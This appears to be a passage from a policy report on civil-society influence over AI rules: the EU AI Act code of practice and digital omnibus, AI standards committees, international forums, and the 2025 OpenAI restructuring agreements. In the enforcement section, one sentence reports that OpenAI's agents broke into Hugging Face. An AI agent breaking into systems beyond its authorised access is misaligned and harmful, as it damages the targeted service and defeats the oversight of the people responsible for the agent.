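The second draft divided risks into two lists. Developers had to assess "systemic" risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but only had to consider "additional" risks. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for it to be moved, and the third draft moved it to the optional list.

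The matching words are good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that lobbying caused the change, because the companies also had a legal argument and the chairs might have reached the same conclusion by reading the law. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing several of the risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process over industry's influence on it. Other groups stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would fall further without them, although one representative worried that they were helping to "rubber stamp" the result.

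The final code of July 2025 reversed some of the earlier losses. Every signatory with a model in the top tier must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their own list of further systemic risks, but they decide which of these to include. The protests may have helped, since the improvement came after them, but the chairs settled the final text in private.

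The demand for outside testing fared better. In early 2025, two think tanks, The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique, asked 44 civil-society organisations to rank ten priorities. Independent audits of general-purpose AI came second, with an average score of 6.52 out of 10, behind legal "red lines" at 7.25. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) recommended that the code make such audits mandatory. It came out on 2 April, just after the deadline for comments on the third draft, though the idea was already being discussed. The final code requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

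That is more than California or New York requires, and the companies resisted it. But a non-profit representative who took part said the resistance was "nothing compared to" what the industry did on copyright. The second draft would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

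### Who signed

A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has to obey the Act, and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly.

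### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act in a package called the digital omnibus, which also covered data protection. It said it wanted to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive. By then, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had reached €151 million, up from €113 million two years earlier. The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), which compares the proposals with the industry's lobbying papers. This comparison is a simple form of preference attainment, and it can be extended to the adopted text.

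| Issue | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duties for high-risk systems | At least 12 months after technical standards are ready | 6 or 12 months after standards or other support is ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Public registration of systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Abolish it | Abolish it | Kept |
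| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow it for all AI systems and models | Extend it beyond high-risk systems | Allowed beyond high-risk systems in exceptional cases |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Pause the whole Act (Meta) | No general pause | No delay |

Borg Bugeja's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026) describes the proposal in the third column, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the final text.

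Industry got the delay it wanted, which is 16 months for systems such as recruitment software. The new dates are the latest ones the Commission had suggested, so the duties cannot start sooner even if the standards are ready, but companies cannot count on more time if the standards are late again.

The industry's clearest loss was over the registration rule. Companies had won the right to decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and the public register was meant to let others check. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now called the proposed removal of the register the "most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Legislators kept it. Many groups had attacked the proposal, but so had parties from the left to the centre of Parliament, and it is hard to separate the groups' influence from the parties'.

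The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and a provider can break it without intending such a use if the use was foreseeable and its safeguards were inadequate. In 2025 groups had objected that the code's third draft made measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary, but they failed to get stronger protection into the code.

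Parliament adopted the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Amnesty International had warned in *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) that the wider package would weaken protections for privacy and against harmful AI. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

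### Enforcement against the developers

Developers have had to comply with the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself. However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

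Just before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to its leaders, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Commission moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

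The letter may have encouraged this, but the Commission would have had trouble explaining a slow start after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said investigations were a possible next step.

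The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA have asked EU leaders to be ready to impose fines and even remove models from the market, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

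Outsiders have some new ways to take part. The Commission has opened one channel for complaints about breaches of the Act and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In November the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs, to represent non-commercial views. These changes only give outsiders access, but a complaint with good evidence could help an office with so few staff.

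### Whether influence fell as the procedure became more technical

| Demand | The Act, 2024 | Final code, 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts test the models | "As appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | The Commission is asking developers how they do it |
| Developers assess risks to rights | Included in the definition of systemic risk | Must be considered, but developers decide which ones count | Unchanged |
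| Developers disclose training content | Public summary | Softer copyright duties than in early drafts | Formal requests to companies without a detailed summary |
| Rules against AI-made child abuse material | No specific ban | Not a compulsory risk | Banned |

The path from Parliament's position to the code's third draft looks like quiet politics. Civil-society groups did best in the public vote of June 2023, lost ground in the trilogues, and lost more in a drafting process that few outsiders could follow. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, which covers 56 EU policy issues, fits this pattern. It found that citizen groups had the edge over business in deciding what the EU discusses, which suggests that companies' advantage lies in the later stages, when the details are settled.

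The rest of the record fits less well. The final code was stronger than the third draft, although the chairs finished it in private. The code is also firmer on outside testing than the law, which elected politicians wrote. The legislature voted in public to delay the high-risk rules.

Between 2023 and 2025, the Commission also turned towards competitiveness, and the Trump administration began pressing it to weaken the code. Even a completely open drafting process that spring might therefore have produced much the same third draft.

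The code's voluntary status may have mattered more than its secrecy. In early 2025, Meta and Google both hinted that they might not sign. A code without the main developers would have been "a joke", in one civil-society participant's words, so the drafters had a reason to make concessions to keep them in. Companies had no such leverage over the Act itself because it binds them whether or not they agree.

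The technical process also treated civil-society groups differently. Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, the main concerns of the catastrophic-risk groups, stayed on the compulsory list of risks throughout, while discrimination came off it. This is probably because these groups' demands suited a law that defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, and required less extra work from developers, who were already testing for most of these risks. The catastrophic-risk groups may instead have been more persuasive.

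Meta will be the best indication of how much the groups won on outside testing. Virkkunen describes such testing as an obligation under the Act, but the firm requirement is in the code, which Meta refused to sign. If the Commission makes Meta use independent evaluators, the demand for outside testing, which the trilogues weakened to "as appropriate", will have become binding in practice.

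## Technical standards committees and intergovernmental forums

The code of practice covers the most capable models. For high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, the Commission asked private standards bodies to work out the details of the AI Act. Campaigners can join the committees that write these standards and argue over the wording, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Campaigners can also take part in treaty talks and summits, but governments make the decisions.

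### How a standard is made

Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. All four are private organisations, and their members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. At ISO and the IEC, a standard normally goes through these steps:

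1. A national body proposes a new standard. The other members vote on whether to start work, and several of them have to promise experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. National bodies nominate its members, who then speak for themselves. The group's leader, the convenor, judges when it has reached consensus, which means that no important interest still firmly opposes a substantial point. Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree.
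3. National bodies comment on the draft, and the working group revises it.
4. National bodies vote in a 12-week ballot. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the ballot leads to technical changes, a shorter one follows on the final text. ISO and the IEC then publish the standard and sell it.

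Each country has one vote. If 28 participating countries vote, eight can block the draft, because eight is more than a quarter.

CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, but their work can begin with a request from the Commission. They submit a finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote that gives larger countries more weight. If the standard is meant to support an EU law, the Commission checks it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Citation creates a legal presumption that following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

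European committees also borrow heavily from the international ones. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that 35 percent of CEN's standards and 81 percent of CENELEC's were adopted directly from international ones. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Someone who joins only the European committee may therefore arrive after others have settled much of the wording.

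Outsiders can't easily follow the drafting. CEN-CENELEC's rules say that working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else attended or which organisations those people work for. Even the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to bring more people into the process, tells readers that ongoing projects are confidential and that they should ask their national body for details.

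### Why civil-society experts have no vote

A campaign group usually joins standards work through its national standards body. It pays a membership fee, joins the "mirror committee" that decides the country's position, and can ask that committee to nominate the group's expert to a European or international working group. The expert can then propose text and object to other people's, but the national body votes on the draft, so the expert also has to persuade the mirror committee.

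Civil-society groups have difficulty influencing standards where they have few allies on the national mirror committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that only two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, came from civil society. Civil-society members made up about 4 percent of the French committee. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

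The second way to take part in standards committees is through an organisation that EU law recognises as representing a neglected interest. The four "Annex III" organisations represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). They may join European committees and receive EU funding to do so, but they cannot vote. According to the European Commission, the average annual operating grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover work on standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The four organisations have no automatic right to join the international committees.

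A Microsoft engineer has no personal vote, but a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A delegation's head must present the position agreed at home, which limits this advantage, but usually has a strong influence on that position.

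### Who sits on the EU's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people clearly described as members in others' posts, and a few it found through conference biographies and similar pages.

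It identified 143 people, of whom 55 percent worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 were in other categories. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four at Microsoft.

The method misses members who don't mention their membership online, and the group could not confirm every membership. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who reports being a member, but there may be some. For instance, consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, while a campaigner worried about the confidentiality rules might not mention it.

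The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the study missed at least 57 people. If there were exactly 200 and the 143 people it counted were all members, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 67.5 percent, and the share from civil society from 6.5 to 35 percent. The lower figure in each range assumes that none of the missing people belonged to that group, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

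The Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil-society experts were clearly more numerous than in work on other product-safety laws. This may be true, since most such laws do not deal with discrimination or privacy.

A year later the Commission gave a different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. It said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a members-only platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered.

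The two counts may describe the same committee. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample called themselves independent, the share of people who did not work directly for a company would be 62 percent. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how many represent a technology company. The Commission says it cannot see the experts' employers either, because the list it can access shows only which national body appointed each person.

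### What the work is like

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. One, from a non-profit, said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Büthe and Mattli's research suggests that by then it may be too late to change much. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting members' views while also attending the meetings was a full-time job.

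Several interviewees said that large companies could make agreement look wider than it was. One recalled hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, then finding out that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

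Many of these witnesses were anonymous, and a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying chose them. But the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits. The few campaigners and independent experts said in interviews that they were active in the working groups and making a difference, but they were less sure that their changes would survive the national bodies' vote.

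### Changes to the standards

The biggest known dispute in JTC 21 was about quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to check its own work. American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Critics on the committee objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. ISO also defined risk as risk to the organisation, which, according to one expert, could have let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

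The companies lost when the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act and JTC 21 went through it line by line to write a European standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the new standard's publication in July 2026. On 14 October it became the first standard under the Act to give companies a presumption of compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

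Civil society can claim only part of the credit. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) states that ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but it does not show which words ANEC changed. The Commission's opinion was probably decisive, since the Commission could refuse to cite the standard. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 and reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, so a campaigner who is losing an argument in a working group can still take it to Commission officials.

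The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies had wanted the delay, but they offered no proof. Other standards were late too. According to Legal 500, legislators gave the late standards as one reason for using the digital omnibus to postpone the high-risk duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows that some drafts were still in public consultation that summer.

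The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity, provides a clearer case of a group shaping a standard, though outside the AI Act. It drew up principles for how digital services should treat children, and in 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published a standard on age-appropriate services whose title includes the words "Based on the 5Rights Principles for Children". CEN and CENELEC issued their own version in 2023 as a workshop agreement, which does not need a formal vote of the national bodies. A workshop agreement has less authority than a full standard, and this one does not give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

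Civil society has also changed the committee's procedures. The task group on inclusiveness exists because ETUC and SBS proposed it, and an ETUC representative has chaired it since January 2023.

### What the courts added

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made it hard to argue that standards are only technical advice and that there is therefore little reason to demand public access to them.

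The first came from a dispute over a building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had used crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt, and a mineral in the rock made the floors swell and crack. The case raised the question of whether the rock met a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such a standard. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It based this partly on the Commission's role in requesting standards and subjecting the work to "detailed monitoring".

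Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then used that reasoning to request free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice sided with the non-profits and found an overriding public interest in letting people read the law. The two groups won one of civil society's clearest victories on standards without needing a seat on a committee.

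The ruling helps readers of a finished standard much more than people who want to change one.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend the argument to the drafting stage. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. On 16 July, before it received an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, in a separate complaint from the one about consultants on the code of practice. In August the Commission replied that it did not hold the documents, and the Observatory did not ask it to reconsider.

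The complaint's main demands were that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that the James Elliott judgment made it responsible for monitoring the process and checking the results, but argued that a draft is not yet law, so the ruling on public access does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because it said this would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

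That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why their employers' names must stay secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In a letter of 30 April, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman noted that the court had left open whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal tools the Commission could use to demand more openness.

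On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of their work, and that it was trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

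Two days later, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a headline that sounds more favourable to the complainant than the finding was. The inquiry got the Commission to explain its position in detail and disclose the questionnaire's main result. But the Ombudsman cannot force an institution to act, and her suggestions are at most a public statement.

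New legislation could do more than the Ombudsman, who could only encourage openness. The Commission has proposed to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards, and *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the main changes. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, promotes open-source software and supports the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint probably did not prompt the revision, because the Commission had published its evaluation of the old regulation a month earlier, in June 2025. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so campaigners can now press elected politicians for more openness.

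Under the existing regulation, Parliament or a national government can formally object to a harmonised standard that falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. A group that loses in the committee could ask either of them to object, but companies may already be using the standard by then.

### Standards that reach frontier models

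None of this European work directly sets rules for frontier models. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. A frontier developer would use EN 18286 if it supplied a recruitment system, for example, but the standard does not cover how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, a subject the code of practice covers for now. The Act allows a harmonised standard for general-purpose models to take over the code's role later. National bodies would then vote on questions that independent experts settled in 2025.

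Frontier developers can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Certification shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, works more openly. It publishes free drafts and takes comments from anyone. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on benchmarking language models, and in February it started an initiative on standards for AI agents. The guidance is voluntary, but it could affect what large developers have to report about standards under California's SB 53.

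NIST revised an earlier draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models after public comments. The second version, from January 2025, gave more attention to openly published models. Both companies and non-profits had asked for this, so it is hard to attribute the change to either group.

Standards that auditors can use are the most urgent need, because Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. New standards are also due under the White House accord and from Britain's AI Security Institute. Groups that campaigned for audits have a strong reason to comment on these texts, because weak standards would let an auditor approve almost anything. But unlike CEN-CENELEC, neither the White House nor the institute has to hold a ballot or a public enquiry, so these groups may have nothing to comment on until the text is finished.

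### Treaty talks, the UN and summits

| Forum | Access for civil society | What the text or mandate contains |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, 2022–2024 | Observers in full sessions, but not in the drafting group | Binding on states that ratify; flexible duties for private companies |
| UN scientific panel | Individuals could apply; governments approved the members | Scientific reports that may not prescribe policy |
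| UN dialogue | Groups can take part alongside governments | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Invitation only | Declaration, and voluntary testing of models by governments |
| Paris summit, 2025 | More than 11,000 contributions to public consultations | Non-binding declaration, without the United States or Britain |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments and companies signed | Voluntary promises on testing and serious incidents |

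The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. Campaign groups had observer status on the committee responsible, but in January 2023 the governments moved the drafting to a smaller group that only governments could attend. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders.

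The groups could still comment in the full sessions. They mainly demanded that the treaty cover private companies as fully as public authorities and not exempt national security. The governments refused both demands. The final text, adopted in May 2024, lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address the risks by other measures. That choice matters a great deal for frontier AI because private companies build nearly all of it. Groups that wanted to ban certain uses got a weaker clause requiring states to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed.

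Exclusion from the drafting group probably made it harder for civil-society groups to contest particular phrases. It is less likely to have decided the outcome on companies and national security, because governments disagreed among themselves on these points and needed a text that the United States might sign. But an observer in the room could have reported which governments were blocking which proposals, and groups could then have put pressure on those governments at home.

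In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two new bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Academics and experts from campaign groups could apply without a government's backing, and more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General chose the list of members, but the General Assembly had to approve it, which it did in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

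The panel's mandate allows it to summarise evidence but not to tell governments what to do, and it does not cover military AI. The panel can help campaigners indirectly, since a finding from 40 scientists approved by most governments would be harder to dismiss than the same claim from campaigners.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Groups from countries without AI legislation may gain the most from attending, if they can afford the trip. The dialogue cannot adopt rules, so groups that speak there can at best influence the co-chairs' summary and what governments negotiate later.

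The AI summits offer a rough test of whether openness produces stronger agreements. Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations, including large union federations, complained to the British prime minister that the event excluded the people AI would affect most. Yet several governments and leading companies agreed there that governments should test new models before release. The Paris summit of February 2025 consulted far more widely but produced nothing as specific on frontier models. Governments' willingness to act seems to have mattered more than the number of people they consulted, though two summits are too few to be sure, and a new American administration had taken office just before Paris.

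France tried again with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

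The Call includes the outside testing and incident reporting that campaign groups had requested for years, but that alone doesn't make it a success for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed the EU's code of practice, which has firmer rules on outside testing. The Call would have changed more if its signatories had included Meta, which rejected the code. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact addresses many of the same issues.

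## Formal control of AI companies: charters, attorneys general and shareholder votes

An AI company's managers can refuse to sign a summit pledge, but some people have the legal power to overrule them. Directors can dismiss the chief executive or stop a product. Shareholders elect the directors, vote on mergers and can put advisory proposals to an annual meeting. When a charity controls the company, the state officials who supervise charities can also intervene. They did so at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and that case is the best example of what outsiders can win through a company's legal structure.

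### Why two attorneys general could stop OpenAI

A charity has no owners to object if its directors misuse its assets, so American states give that job to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority over the nonprofit because it holds assets and does business in his state.

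Anyone can write to an attorney general, but outsiders usually can't go to court to enforce a charity's purpose. The attorney general does not have to hold a hearing, publish the company's papers or reply. A campaign has to persuade one office and then wait while that office negotiates in private. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because it could not safely restructure if either of them objected.

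### From the December 2024 plan to the May 2025 reversal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and, according to LAist, pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and was to receive any profits above a cap on investors' returns. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business (The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*).

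On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would do this by turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The new company would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and fund work in health care, education and science.

Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, as soon as news of the conversion came out. By January 2025 Bonta was asking OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, as part of what he described as an ongoing investigation (The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025)).

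The best-known public appeals came later. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 17 April a second group, Not For Private Gain, sent both attorneys general an open letter. The group's organisers included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Nathan Calvin of Encode.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May, saying the nonprofit would continue to control the business. It had still not explained what "control" meant. In a letter to the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a controlling shareholder can elect directors but cannot tell them how to run a company. Even directors the nonprofit chose would have to weigh the mission against profit. If they neglected the mission, only large shareholders could sue, and there was no reported case of a shareholder doing so at a Delaware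 public benefit corporation.

The letter asked for the company's founding document to put the mission and OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, above every other interest. It also asked for the nonprofit to get the power to enforce this, including by dismissing directors and executives, or for the company to accept some other independent enforcement.

OpenAI answered the April petition on 15 May, ten days after changing its plan. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) thanked the civic leaders for their work but accused them of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. In July, two leaders of the petitioners' coalition still urged Bonta to continue investigating the company (Aguilar and Bracy, 2025, *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*).

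### What the October 2025 agreements changed

California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and the next day Delaware issued a statement of no objection with largely the same conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the original plan, and the table combines that comparison with the text of California's agreement. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

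| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | Powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints every company director and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | Mission comes before profit | Directors balance mission and profit | Directors may consider only the mission; a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Charter | Comes before profit | Not mentioned | The company publishes it as its principles |
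| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The safety terms were the largest gain over the original plan. The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the directors decide whether a model is safe enough, they are not supposed to consider how much money the company would lose from a delay.

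OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with another careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter, but California's agreement only requires OpenAI to "publish" it and describes it as the principles the company will use. The group acknowledges that the promise to stop and assist is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so it probably does not bind the company legally.

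The nonprofit's stake rose from a rumoured $30 billion to $130 billion, but the stake is hard to judge because the company's total value also rose and outsiders don't know what the profits above the old caps might have been worth. The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this condition could give the people who are supposed to stop a dangerous release a financial reason to hurry.

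### What the nonprofit lost

Before the restructuring, the mission took priority over profit in every decision, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for leaving out lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

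Other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit can give up the special shares that let it appoint directors, and much of California's agreement applies only while it holds those shares. When OpenAI signed the agreement, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

The attorneys general lost some authority over the business as the nonprofit's control shrank, but they gained more regular access. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California. These commitments are binding because either side can take a dispute to San Francisco's Superior Court, though members of the public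 cannot.

### Who can take credit

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, describes itself as "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's reversal (EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026)). The claim about the investigation needs evidence of contacts before the April petition, because both reviews had begun by then. The claim about the reversal is stronger because OpenAI announced in May that it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI had a reason to present its retreat as a response to what it had heard, but it did not have to mention the civic leaders.

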